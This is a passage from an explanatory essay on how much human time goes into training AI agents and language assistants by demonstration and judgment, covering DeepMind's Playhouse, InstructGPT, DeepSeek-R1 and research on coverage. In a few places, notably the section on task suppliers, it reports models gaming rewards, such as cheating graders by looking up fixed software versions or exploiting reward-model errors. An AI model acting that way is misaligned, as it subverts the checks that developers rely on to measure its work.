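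The rounds also took a lot of people's time. If the episodes lasted the usual five minutes, people spent about 4,600 hours giving instructions in the first round, for a gain of 29 percentage points, and 5,500 hours in the second, for a gain of 15. Marking took additional time. The rounds covered only one kind of request, and the agent already succeeded more than a quarter of the time before they began.

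### An estimate of the human hours

DeepMind hasn't published a breakdown of the working time, so the table below is an estimate based on the number and length of the episodes. It leaves out breaks, contractor training and the researchers' own work.

| Work | Basis | Person-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Playroom demonstrations | 610,608 episodes of 55 seconds, two people | 18,700 |
| Playhouse demonstrations | 310,075 episodes of 5 minutes, two people | 51,700 |
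| Playing the judged episodes | 364,690 episodes of 5 minutes, at least one person | 30,400 or more, partly included in the row above |
| Marking the judged episodes | 30,400 hours of video, 1.2 raters on average | 36,500 at normal speed |
| Testing agents | more than 500 agents at up to 30 hours each | about 15,000 |

The figure for marking is the least certain, because raters could skim. If they watched the video at four times normal speed, they needed about 9,000 hours. The row above it covers the time people spent giving the agent something to do, which has to happen before anyone can judge how it did. That takes the full five minutes, however quickly a rater can skim the recording. Some of the judged episodes showed two people and may come from the demonstrations, in which case the table counts that playing time twice.

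The final agent learned from both the Playhouse demonstrations and the judgments. Ignoring the overlap, the demonstrations took about 52,000 person-hours and the judgments took between 40,000 and 67,000, so evaluation took about as much human time as the demonstrations, even with a competent agent.

The human time looks better when divided by the number of instructions. The Playhouse recordings contain 778,808 differently worded instructions, so the demonstrations took about four minutes of human time per instruction and the judgments added at most about five more. Many of these instructions are rewordings of much the same request, so the time per distinct task was longer.

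The last row covers evaluation alone, with no agent trained. To measure one agent in live sessions, people played about 2,200 five-minute episodes with it, or 183 hours. The team couldn't rely on automatic measures alone. Agents' skill at predicting human actions had a rank correlation of only 0.46 with people's ratings of them, where 1 would mean that both put the agents in the same order. The programmed tests had a correlation of 0.64 with those ratings.

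The team therefore built a Standardised Test Suite. The software replays the beginning of a recorded episode, hands control to the agent after the request, and records what it does. Raters then watch the video and mark whether the agent succeeded. This takes less than a sixth of the human hours that live evaluation does, and the results have a correlation of 0.81 with live ratings. With 25% fewer raters, the team could test 5.5 times as many agents a month. It used the time saved to test more agents, so total evaluation time may not have fallen by much.

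In live testing, people gave easier instructions to weaker agents without being told to. This makes agents' scores hard to compare, but it would help an agent that is just starting to learn, because it is more likely to succeed at an easier task and be rewarded. The 1/p calculation assumes that the evaluator keeps asking for the same thing.

All these figures may be too low. DeepMind says the project collected more than 25 years of real-time interactions with hundreds of participants, which is over 219,000 hours, or about 120 years of full-time work. The two sets of demonstrations, the judged episodes and the tower rounds add up to only about 75,000 hours of play, even if none overlap, and DeepMind doesn't say what the rest consists of.

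### Two missing comparisons

The programme showed that the proposed order works, since imitation produced an agent that people could work with and their judgments then made it much better. It did not show whether this order saved human time, because the team never trained an agent from scratch on judgments. DeepMind writes that without imitation, agents "just move randomly and speak nonsense" and are almost impossible to give feedback to. The 2021 paper calls the alternative infeasible unless the interactions could happen at an enormous scale and a fast enough pace.

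For open-ended requests this is very plausible, because nobody can hold a five-minute conversation with a robot that types random words. It is less obvious for a single kind of request, where marks for progress give partial credit and a rater can tell when a clumsy robot happens to bump into the right block. The team could have tested this on tower building by giving an untrained agent the same 121,000 episodes' worth of human attention. The agent would probably have done far worse than 72%, but the size of the difference would have shown how many judgments the demonstrations replaced.

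The team also did not spend the same time on more demonstrations. Playing and marking the judged episodes took perhaps as long as recording a second Playhouse set of the same size. In the 2020 and 2021 experiments, imitation kept improving with more data, and the team thought they still had too little. The plateau on the "Position" test shows only that repeating the same recordings had stopped helping. More recordings would not have taken the agent past its demonstrators, as the second round of judgments did with towers, but they might have closed part of the gap to the human rate.

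### How far a judgment carries

The team describes reward models built from human judgments as "expensive, dynamic, and *local*". Because of these properties, the second round of the tower experiment needed 66,000 new episodes.

Later tests in the same house suggest that some human judgments stay useful when the agent changes. In *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*, Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023) trained networks to decide from video whether an agent had done what the setter asked, using 546,887 episodes that people had judged. A network built for the purpose was right 80.6% of the time on episodes like those in training, and 85.4% of the time on new agents doing familiar tasks. (These figures average the accuracy on successes and on failures, so guessing would score 50%.) People agreed with one another about 88% of the time. However, the new agents weren't being trained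 to maximise the network's score, and an agent that is will tend to find behaviour that the network wrongly judges successful.

The same network scored 49.9% on unfamiliar tasks, such as hitting a candle with a pillow when no earlier instruction had involved hitting. It had learned to recognise particular tasks and did no better than chance on the others.

In 2022, the Interactive Agents Team hoped to reduce the need for data by starting with models trained on internet text and images. These might provide a broader behavioural prior, so that reinforcement learning would need much less human input. In 2023, Du and colleagues tested part of this idea by using one such model, Flamingo, as the judge. Without further training, it did little better than chance in the Playhouse. After training on the same half a million human verdicts, it matched the purpose-built network on familiar tasks and reached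 59.3% on unfamiliar ones. Internet data therefore helped the judge generalise slightly but didn't replace the human verdicts.

Google DeepMind made more progress with the actor than Du and colleagues had with the judge. *SIMA 2* (2025) describes an agent built on its Gemini model that plays many video games and also trained in the Playhouse. Gemini had learned about objects and language from other data before it was trained on any gameplay, yet recordings of human players make up most of the agent's training data by volume. The saving in human time came later, in games the agent had never played. Gemini models set the tasks and scored the attempts, and the agent learned new skills in those games without people demonstrating or judging them.

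## Language assistants: human text as the starting behaviour

Gemini had a head start in the Playhouse because it had already learned from human text, like the models behind all chatbots. Pre-training, the first and longest stage of their training, is behavioural cloning with the same loss as in DeepMind's playroom. The writer is the demonstrator, the text so far is the situation, and the next token is the writer's action.

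According to *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its model DeepSeek-V3-Base on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books. Typing that much text at 40 words a minute would take more than four billion hours, whereas DeepMind's Playhouse recordings took about 52,000. DeepSeek needed almost no new human time for the text, because people had already written it for their own purposes and engineers only had to collect and filter it.

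However, most of this text doesn't demonstrate an assistant's task, which is to carry out requests. On a web page, the text after a request may be another request. When OpenAI's researchers asked the company's GPT-3 model, in French, for a story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, it instead produced three more story ideas, which is a plausible way to continue a page of writing exercises.

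### How OpenAI trained InstructGPT

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) turned GPT-3 into an assistant called InstructGPT. They used the order the Interactive Agents Group had recommended, with imitation first and judgments afterwards. About 40 contractors did most of the human work.

| Stage | New human work | Amount of training data |
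|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Almost none | GPT-3's original collection of text |
| Imitating written answers | Contractors write answers to prompts | 12,725 demonstrations |
| Fitting a reward model | Contractors rank four to nine responses to each prompt | 33,207 prompts |
| Reinforcement learning | None | 31,144 prompts, 256,000 responses |

At first the contractors also had to write the prompts, because people rarely sent instructions to a model that didn't follow them. In early 2021, OpenAI released a model trained on some of the demonstrations, and it was good enough that customers began to give it real tasks. Customers supplied four fifths of the prompts for ranking and all of the prompts for reinforcement learning. DeepMind, by contrast, had to pay people to think up requests throughout its project.

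The demonstrations were few and short. Answers to the contractors' own prompts averaged 38 tokens, and answers to customers' prompts averaged 88. Software produced some of the 12,725 demonstrations by recombining the examples a contractor had written for a single instruction. Ranking probably took more human time, because the contractors read each response, graded it from 1 to 7 and answered a series of yes-or-no questions about it before putting the whole set in order.

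A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairs, but they aren't independent judgments, because if A beats B and B beats C, then A must also beat C. Nine responses can be ordered in 362,880 ways, so a ranking provides at most 18.5 bits. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled the pairs together as if they were separate answers, the reward model overfitted (learned the particular examples too closely) after seeing the data once. Keeping all the pairs from each prompt together solved this.

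OpenAI's contractors ranked somewhere between 133,000 and 299,000 responses to train the reward model, about as many as the language model then produced in one run of reinforcement learning. In the 2017 experiments, by contrast, people saw only about 0.5% of an Atari agent's play. The later reward model saved human evaluation time because OpenAI reused it to train assistants of three sizes.

Human raters preferred InstructGPT to the model that had only imitated demonstrations, and preferred that model to GPT-3, even when GPT-3 was given a carefully written prompt. In direct comparisons of the largest models, they chose InstructGPT's response over GPT-3's 85% of the time and over the imitating model's 73% of the time. They even preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. These ratings don't show how well training on human rankings would have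 worked without demonstrations, because every model that went through reinforcement learning had first imitated demonstrations.

The researchers also tried demonstrations that required no new human time. They trained one copy of GPT-3 on about a million examples from FLAN, a public collection, and another on about a million from T0, a similar one. Both models did slightly worse than the one that had imitated the contractors, so the match between the demonstrations and the intended task mattered more than the number of demonstrations. FLAN and T0 contained many tasks that software can score easily, such as classification, while more than half of customers' requests were for open-ended writing or ideas.

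### The drift penalty

During reinforcement learning, a response earned the reward model's score minus a penalty for departing from the starting policy:

reward = r(x, y) − β × ln[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

Here x is the prompt, y is the response and r is the reward model's score. The current policy gives the response a probability of π(y|x), and the policy trained to imitate the demonstrations gives it π₀(y|x). The researchers set β, the strength of the penalty, to 0.02.

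Suppose a response has 100 tokens, and training has made each of them 1.65 times as likely as at the start. The natural logarithm of 1.65 is about 0.5, so the logarithms for the whole response add up to about 50, and the penalty is about 0.02 × 50 = 1. In this kind of reward model, a reward that is higher by 1 means that people should prefer the response 73% of the time. The change is therefore worth making only if the reward model predicts a stronger preference than that.

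The penalty works because most of the ranked responses came from models that had only imitated demonstrations, so the reward model is most reliable for responses that such a model might write. The penalty makes the reward model's errors on other responses harder to exploit, but a large enough error still outweighs it. The penalty also discourages unusual responses that people would have liked.

The formula shows why coverage matters too. If training reached the best possible policy for this reward, the probability of each response would be proportional to

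π₀(y|x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

A response that starts with a probability of zero stays at zero, however good it is. One that starts with a tiny probability could in theory become common, but the model has to produce it at least once during training to learn from it.

OpenAI also kept training the model to imitate ordinary human text during reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning had made the model worse at some standard tests, such as answering questions about a passage and translating from French. Making the penalty 100 times as strong did not repair the damage. Mixing in eight examples of the original training text for every response repaired most of it and hardly changed people's ratings. DeepMind also continued cloning during reinforcement learning in the Playhouse, but OpenAI could use text it already had.

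### A model that skipped the written demonstrations

DeepSeek left out the second and third stages when it trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero. It started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, gave the model problems in maths, programming and logic, and used software to check the answers. A maths answer earned a reward if it matched the known solution, and a program earned one if it passed a set of tests. A second reward encouraged the model to put its reasoning and answer in the right places. The model attempted each problem 16 times, and DeepSeek trained it by comparing the attempts.

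R1-Zero's success rate on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Training took 10,400 steps of 512 attempts each, about 5.3 million attempts. A person who spent one minute evaluating each one would have needed almost 89,000 hours.

R1-Zero is consistent with the argument that an agent needs a behavioural prior. It skipped demonstrations written for the purpose, but it had already learned to imitate trillions of tokens of human writing, including a great deal of mathematics and code. *DeepSeek-R1* credits this text with enabling the model to produce plausible solutions, which reinforcement learning could then pick out and strengthen. If all problems are equally hard, a group of 16 attempts contains at least one success 93% of the time at a success rate of 15.6%, but only 1.6% of the time at a success rate of 0.1%.

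DeepSeek's failures fit this explanation. Its early experiments with two smaller models, of 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, brought no meaningful improvement on AIME, and the models started to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. But size wasn't the only factor, because Qwen2-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics, reached 22.3% after about 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, while the standard version, trained to follow instructions, scored 7.9%. Qwen2-Math-7B came out before the first reasoning models, so it is unlikely to have copied their solutions from the web. The original training text of DeepSeek-V3-Base did include many answers written by OpenAI's models, which makes that experiment a less clean test.

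### Why R1 brought back examples

R1-Zero could solve problems, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. It was also weak at writing and general questions. For its successor, R1, DeepSeek therefore prepared several thousand examples of readable reasoning.

R1-Zero generated solutions, and software kept the correct, legible ones. Annotators rewrote some of these in a more natural style. Another language model used the rewritten solutions as examples for rewriting more, and people checked the results. Most of the human work was editing and checking, which normally takes less time than solving a competition problem from scratch and explaining every step.

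DeepSeek then started again from the base model and trained it to imitate the examples. The resulting model scored 59.0% on AIME, well below R1-Zero's 77.9% but far above the 15.6% from which R1-Zero had started. It scored 71.7% on a test of following instructions, compared with R1-Zero's 46.6%. Further training, including two rounds of reinforcement learning, brought R1 to 79.8% on AIME and 83.3% on instructions. The examples chiefly made the model more pleasant to use. DeepSeek gives this as its main reason for adding them, and R1 ended only slightly ahead of R1-Zero in mathematics.

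Tasks without a reliable automatic check still depended on imitation. For these, DeepSeek used human annotators to help prepare examples and ran only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning. It used rewards from a model of people's preferences only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final round. When these rewards were used for more steps, the predicted reward kept rising while the model got worse at programming. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) argues that such rewards were feasible only because earlier stages had already made the model's reasoning robust.

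### Where people's time goes now

Since then, much human work has moved from judging responses to building tasks that software can score. "More than half of the training work we do involves reinforcement learning," a manager at the data company Scale AI told Kantrowitz (2026). Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and their suppliers for a newsletter of the research institute Epoch AI. A typical order to a supplier might include a working copy of a spreadsheet program, assignments to complete in it, and a grader for each one.

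Most assignments cost between $200 and $2,000. At $100 an hour, that would pay for two to 20 hours of work, although the price also covers the supplier's other costs. Finding experts is easier than managing them and checking their work. Graders usually need many revisions because models find ways to cheat, such as looking up a later version of the software in which someone has fixed the bug.

These buyers have put the 2020 argument about rare successes into their specifications. Several interviewees wanted a model to succeed in at least 2% to 3% of its attempts, or at least once in 64 or 128. Rates this low are acceptable because nobody has to watch the failures. If the model never succeeds, the task may be impossible, and the supplier may need another person to solve it without seeing the answer. Once the success rate reaches about 70%, a laboratory might replace the task with a harder one.

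People still write demonstrations, often along with the criteria for scoring them. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026), a Chinese news article, describes a writer who found work through the data company Mercor. She and several hundred others invented requests for a chatbot, wrote an ideal answer to each and listed in detail what made it ideal. Each task took several hours, and other workers then reviewed it. On her next project, she rated existing conversations between people and a chatbot.

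Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. If they averaged ten hours each, they would work 300,000 hours a week, more than the 219,000 hours of interaction that DeepMind collected in its entire project. The hours have also become more expensive. Christiano and colleagues based their 2017 estimate on the US minimum wage of about $7 an hour. In early December 2026, AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, which tracks job advertisements, found offers of up to $300 an hour for experts in law, medicine and finance.

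For agents that operate computers, internet text is less useful because it rarely records where people click. In April 2026, Meta announced that it would log its employees' keystrokes and mouse clicks, arguing that its models needed "real examples of how people actually use" computers (Toohey, 2026, *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*). Such recordings take almost no extra working time, since employees are doing their jobs anyway. However, more than 1,500 people signed a petition against the programme, and Meta allowed staff to pause the recording for up to half an hour at a time or ask for an exemption. In June, Meta decided to suspend the programme over security concerns (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Meta investigates security concerns of internal mouse-tracking tech used to track employees*). Accounts conflict on whether any model ever learned from the recordings (Token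 Runner, 2026, *Teaching AI to Do Your Job*).

### When one judgment takes an hour

A behavioural prior reduces the number of attempts a person has to judge, but not the time needed to judge each one. In *GDPval* (2025), an OpenAI test of how well models do professional work, experts compared documents and other results without knowing whether a person or a model had produced them. Each comparison took over an hour on average, about 900 times as long as the three to five seconds people needed to compare short clips of simulated robots. At that rate, the 700 comparisons that taught a robot to run in 2017 would take more than 700 hours. The experts also had to write detailed justifications, so a simple choice might have been quicker.

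The answers are also uncertain, since two experts agreed only 71% of the time. As a rough illustration, suppose each pair has one correct answer, either answer is equally likely to be correct, and experts make mistakes independently. Agreement of 71% then means that each expert is right about 82% of the time, and one choice provides only a third of a bit of information. The written justifications contain much more information, but a reward model that learns only from choices can't use it. OpenAI's automated grader was faster and agreed with the experts 66% of the time.

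This explains why laboratories will pay for many hours of work on a single automatically scored task. If building one takes ten hours and judging an attempt by hand takes one, building the task saves time from the eleventh attempt onwards, and saves 54 hours for a group of 64 attempts. The saving disappears if the grader rewards the wrong thing, as DeepMind's programmed rewards did when people gave the instructions. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many programs can pass the same tests although some are much better designed than others.

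Another approach is to judge a long attempt in parts, as DeepMind's raters did when they marked progress within an episode. DeepSeek tried rewarding individual steps of its models' reasoning but gave up because it was hard to define a step and to decide whether one was correct, automatic labels were unreliable, and labelling by hand would have taken too much work. Even an expert may not know whether a half-finished long proof or financial analysis is on the right track, whereas anyone could see that the robot in the Playhouse had picked up the right duck.

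## Language-model experiments that vary the starting policy

R1-Zero could already solve about one competition problem in six when its reward training began. Several research groups have since varied the initial success rate of small language models, given each version the same reward training and compared the results. Software calculates all the rewards, so these experiments test the 1/p reasoning but don't measure human evaluation time.

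### Measuring coverage

In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) compare a model with the source of its training data, such as the people who wrote the text. Their coverage profile is defined for any number N:

coverage profile at N = the probability that the source gives an answer that it favours at least N times as much as the model does

Suppose that writers answer a certain question in three ways, and two models have learned to imitate them.

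| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writers | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Model 1 | 80% | 19.9% | 0.1% |
| Model 2 | 10% | 30% | 60% |

The coverage profile at N is the share of the writers' answers that they give at least N times as often as the model does, so lower is better. The writers give answer C 10% of the time, which is 100 times as often as model 1 does. The ratios for the other two answers are small, so model 1's profile at N = 50 is 10%. Model 2's largest ratio is 6, for answer A, so its profile at N = 50 is zero. N can be read as a number of attempts. In 100 attempts, model 1 has a 9.5% chance of giving answer C at least once, about the same as the writers' chance in a single attempt.

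Model 2 is nevertheless the worse imitator by the usual measure, the KL divergence, which averages the natural logarithm of these ratios over the writers' answers. This is the part of the prediction loss that a better model could remove. Model 1 scores 0.41 and model 2 scores 0.90, so an engineer who went by prediction loss would choose model 1. If C is the only correct answer, that is a bad choice, because reward training would need about 1,000 attempts per success with model 1, compared with fewer than two with model 2.

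### Why prediction loss is a poor guide

Chen and colleagues prove that the coverage profile determines how well a model can do if it makes about N attempts and keeps the best one. This holds even when the source is unreliable. For example, if the source answers correctly only 10% of the time and the model's profile at N/10 is 1%, the best of about N attempts falls short by roughly 10%.

Prediction loss gives a much cruder forecast, partly because small errors add up over a long answer. A KL divergence of 0.01 per token adds up to 5 over a 500-token answer. The coverage profile at N is at most the KL divergence divided by (ln N − 1), so N would have to be about 10²² for this bound to guarantee a profile of 10% or less. In an experiment on finding paths through graphs, the models' KL divergence grew in proportion to the length of the answer, but their coverage profile did not. For large N,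 the profile also predicted success better than KL divergence did. During training, KL divergence kept falling while coverage sometimes got worse.

A single omission can make the loss infinite. An answer that writers give once in 1,000 times may not appear among the 500 answers used to train a model. If the model gives that answer a probability of zero, its KL divergence is infinite, but its coverage profile is only 0.1% at any N.

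The same paper explains why imitation tends to produce good coverage. If a model gives a training answer 1/N of the probability that the source gives it, the model's loss on that answer is higher than the source's by ln N. A model that did this for many answers would have a high total loss, so training would tend to produce a different one. This is a theoretical reason to expect cloning to produce a behavioural prior, provided the recordings contain the behaviour people want.

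Engineers usually can't calculate the coverage profile, because nobody knows the writers' exact probabilities. They instead estimate coverage from pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. The proofs also concern choosing the best of several attempts, and Chen and colleagues say the role of coverage in reward training is less well understood.

### Many attempts, few judgments

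*Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) distinguishes the number of responses a model generates from the number that somebody has to score, which the 1/p calculation treats as the same. The paper uses the coverage coefficient, which is the largest ratio of the best policy's probability of a response to the starting policy's. If the coefficient is 1,000, the best policy gives some response 1,000 times as often as the starting policy does.

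They prove that poor coverage makes exploration a lot of work for any algorithm in their framework. In their worst case, only one response among a vast number is good. To find it, an algorithm must do at least one of three things: generate about as many responses as the coverage coefficient, search an exponentially large range of policies, or score at least an eighth of all possible responses. A drift penalty limits the coefficient because it keeps the best policy from straying too far from the starting policy. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the penalty strength β is 0.1, the coefficient is at most e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

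The number of scores doesn't have to grow in the same way. A standard method that scores whatever the model produces may need as many scores as the coverage coefficient. Foster and colleagues propose an algorithm called SpannerSampling, which works in two phases:

1. The starting model generates many pairs of responses. The algorithm asks for scores only when the two responses differ in a way that earlier scores don't cover.
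2. A reward model learns from these scores. The algorithm uses it to choose among further responses from the starting model, has the chosen ones scored, and updates the reward model.

For example, if people have already scored several pairs that differ in politeness, another pair that differs only in politeness isn't worth their time. The number of scores needed depends mainly on how many features of a response matter, and no longer on the coverage coefficient, although the computer still has to generate all the responses.

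This exposes a gap in the 2020 argument, in which a person looks at every attempt. In principle, software could make 1,000 attempts and show a person only a few. However, the proof assumes the reward is a weighted sum of known features, so scores for failures help predict what a success would look like. A person's judgment of whether a robot has put the duck on the shelf may not fit that assumption. Foster and colleagues leave more general models as an open problem and didn't test the algorithm with human judges.

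Coverage can also be much better for single steps than for whole answers. Suppose a good answer takes 20 decisions, and the best policy is twice as likely as the starting policy to make each one. The ratio of their probabilities is 2 for each decision but 2²⁰, or about a million, for the whole answer. Foster and colleagues prove that an algorithm can avoid the larger ratio if it explores step by step from partial answers it has already reached and the best policy has a suitable step-by-step form. Kakade and Langford's proposal to start episodes in useful states relies on much the same effect.

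### A film quote and a maths problem

In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) varied how likely models were to produce one behaviour before reinforcement learning. The behaviour was giving a film quote about life being like a box of chocolates. They trained one version of each model on a mixture of 20% this quote and 80% other film quotes to make the quote more likely, trained another to avoid it, and left a third unmodified. All three versions then went through reinforcement learning. The reward was zero unless the output contained the exact quote, and extra text reduced the reward.

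The table gives each version's chance of producing the quote before and after this training, measured over 10,000 attempts. The number before the B is the model's size in billions of parameters.

| Model | Made more likely | Unmodified | Made less likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 42.8% → 100% | 0.00% → 0.00% | 0.00% → 0.00% |
| Qwen2-7B | 28.8% → 99.6% | 3.52% → 99.9% | 0.00% → 0.00% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 14.0% → 98.7% | 0.48% → 10.0% | 0.00% → 0.00% |
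| Qwen2-1.5B | 8.0% → 92.5% | 0.31% → 0.71% | 0.00% → 0.00% |

Every model that started with a success rate of zero stayed at zero, including the unmodified Qwen3-8B. It was the largest of the four, so size didn't make up for missing coverage. The unmodified Qwen2-7B showed no progress for about 40 training steps and then quickly learned the quote. The unmodified Qwen3-1.7B's success rate rose about twentyfold, although Clay and colleagues write that it "failed entirely".

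They then gave partial credit based on how many letters would have to be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn the output into the quote. With this reward, the unmodified Qwen3-1.7B reached 48.8% instead of 10.0%, and Qwen2-1.5B reached 7.0% instead of 0.71%. But the version of Qwen3-1.7B that already knew the quote produced exact copies less often than with the stricter reward, probably because a near miss earned almost as much as an exact copy.

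A second experiment used one AIME 2025 problem, which asks how many pairs of whole numbers between −100 and 100 satisfy an equation (the answer is 117). The unmodified model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, was right in 3.9% of 128 attempts. Training with a reward for the correct answer alone raised this to 10.2%, while a reward that also gave credit for intermediate steps raised it to 92.2%. A version first trained on the correct answer rose from 26.6% to about 86% with either reward.

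For the partial credit, a larger language model checked five steps of the solution. The first step was worth 0.05 and the last 0.25, so the model being trained could always earn more by continuing. All five steps earned 0.6, as did the answer 118, which results from counting one pair twice. Repeating steps to collect more credit led to a penalty. The version trained to avoid the correct answer never gave it, but its average reward rose to about 0.6, so it had apparently learned almost everything except the last correction.

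Partial credit helped models that already succeeded at least 0.3% of the time, but no model that started at zero ever produced the full quote or the correct answer. These results support a narrower claim than Clay and colleagues' conclusion that a sufficiently detailed and accurate reward can teach behaviour with "vanishing support" in the starting model. In the AIME experiment, they also trained and tested the model on the same problem, so the result doesn't show that it learned to solve others. They had to know the solution and the most likely mistake before they could write the reward, and a simple check of the answer doesn't require that work.

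### Reward training early in pre-training

In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) varied the starting policy without targeting any one answer. They pre-trained a one-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, saved copies along the way, and trained each copy with rewards for correct answers to maths problems.

After 4 billion tokens, or 8% of pre-training, the model solved about 2% of the problems in GSM8K, a test of primary-school maths. Reward training raised this to about 18%. The model attempted each training problem 32 times. If its chance of success were 2% on every problem, it would solve just under half of them at least once.

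Starting this early was unreliable. Between 4 and 10 billion tokens, some runs improved and others did not, although they differed only in random seed. The 18% comes from a run that improved. In one failed run, the model ended up earning little more than the small reward for formatting its answers correctly. From 10 billion tokens onwards, reward training alone worked about as well as first imitating one worked solution per problem and then training on rewards.

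More demonstrations still helped. A model that imitated all the available solutions, about 23 per problem, solved more problems within 8 or 32 attempts than one trained only on rewards. On MATH, a set of harder competition problems, reward training alone also did worse than combining it with imitation. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematical text to pre-training narrowed that gap. A model four times as large started from a higher level but gained no more from reward training.

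Bansal and colleagues also tested whether extra attempts could make up for a weak starting model. They compared 5 attempts per problem with 64, on easy and hard problem sets, and the final results were similar. Models with higher pass@k before reward training, however, generally had better final results.

Four billion tokens is early in training for a language model, but typing that much text would take more than a million hours. Nobody has a comparable supply of recordings for a new robot.

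### Amplifying old abilities or adding new ones

If reward training needs successes to work with, it may only make existing abilities more reliable. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by comparing models before and after reward training, giving both many attempts.

A small example shows why the number of attempts matters. Suppose a model solves each of two problems 5% of the time. Given 256 attempts at each, it will almost certainly solve both. After reward training, it solves the first problem 90% of the time and never solves the second. Its average success rate has risen from 5% to 45%, but its pass@256 has fallen from nearly 100% to 50%.

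Yue and colleagues found that reward training improved success on the first attempt in mathematics, programming and problems with images, but the original models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts. On one maths test, a pre-trained model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its reward-trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem. In another experiment, the average success rate on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell.

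The researchers read one original model's solutions to 25 GSM8K problems that it rarely solved, and found at least one solution with valid reasoning for 24 of them, so lucky guesses don't explain the original models' results. On AIME 2024, an original model could also solve nearly all the problems that its reward-trained version could. Imitating a stronger model, by contrast, raised the success rate at every number of attempts, so demonstrations extended what the model could do.

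Later work mostly confirms the narrowing, though it is not complete. In *Flat-RLVR* (2026), a model trained with a standard reward method lost 6.3% of the problems that the original model could solve and gained 5.4% that it could not. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) found that changing a small fraction of the original model's token choices recovered most of the improvement from reward training. Exaggerating the model's existing preferences did not consistently recover it on AIME, so a few particular decisions seem to matter.

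Clay and colleagues' experiments with random rewards are an extreme case of amplification. When a model trains on only a few prompts, its most common answers receive the most reward by chance and become even more common. With 100 maths prompts, this improved a Qwen model that was already strong in mathematics. It lowered the GSM8K accuracy of another model, OLMo, from 86% to about 32%.

Bansal and colleagues dispute that reward training must narrow a model. When they applied it directly to their pre-trained copies, both pass@1 and pass@32 improved. Pass@32 fell slightly only when the model had first imitated worked solutions, so they blame the imitation stage. Imitation can't be the whole explanation, because Yue and colleagues saw narrowing in maths models that went straight from pre-training to reward training. Thirty-two attempts may also be too few to detect narrowing, since the original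 models in Yue and colleagues' experiments sometimes needed hundreds of attempts to catch up with the reward-trained ones.

A few demonstrations on problems that a model finds hard can prevent the narrowing. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) first gave a model 256 attempts at each training problem. They picked 10 problems that it rarely solved and 10 that were just beyond its ability, trained it to imitate another model's solutions to these, and then continued with rewards. After three such rounds, pass@256 was 9.8 percentage points higher than at the start, averaged over five models and three maths tests. Reward training alone lowered it by 0.5 points. People giving demonstrations could also choose what to demonstrate by looking at where an agent fails.

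### Skills without complete solutions

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that the effect of reward training depends on what the starting model can do, so the dispute has no general answer. If the model sometimes produces complete solutions, training can amplify them. If it has all the skills but can't combine them, it needs help combining them. If it lacks some of the skills, it has to learn those first.

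Qu tested this with two operations on strings of five digits. Operation F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds three to the first digit, keeping only the last digit of the sum. Applying F and then G to 12345 gives 23451 and then 53451. Each test problem combined two to four operations and included both kinds. The models first learned F and G separately, then imitated 0, 100 or 300 examples that combined them, and finally trained on a reward for getting every step right. The table shows their success rates on new combinations before and after reward training. The rates after reward training are averages over three runs.

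| Model | No combined examples | 100 examples | 300 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0% → 0% | 6.4% → 45.2% | 75.1% → 98.8% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0% → 47.6% | 54.8% → 97.9% | 96.0% → 98.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0% → 0% | 4.6% → 31.1% | 19.2% → 86.8% |

Before they saw any combined examples, all three models performed F and G almost perfectly separately, but none solved a combined test problem in 9,600 attempts. Two of them learned nothing from rewards. Gemma improved because it had solved six of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts at each. A model can therefore fail every test attempt and still succeed just often enough in training to learn from rewards.

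Reward training also improved results over many attempts, not only the first. With 100 examples, Qwen2.5-1.5B could solve 7.3% of the problems within 64 attempts before reward training and 32.2% afterwards. Qu counts this as making rare solutions accessible. Whether it is also a new ability depends on the definition, since an answer that a model gives once in 100,000 attempts already has a nonzero probability under its policy but is too rare to be useful.

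The separate skills were harder to measure than complete solutions. Some models had never practised G on its own and failed tests of it, yet after 300 combined examples they used it correctly in some full solutions. Qu concedes that the experiments don't show that testing separate skills improves a forecast based on complete solutions. The experiments also used small models and an artificial task.

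### How good the starting behaviour has to be

The experiments by Clay and colleagues and by Qu roughly indicate how good an agent must be before reward training works, when the reward depends only on full success. Of the 15 model versions that never succeeded when tested beforehand, 14 learned nothing. Those that started with success rates between 0.1% and 6.4% ended anywhere from 0.7% to 99.9%. All those that started at about 8% or higher ended above 85%. The tasks were narrow, so 8% isn't a general threshold, but the results suggest that an agent doesn't have to be good before reward training becomes dependable.

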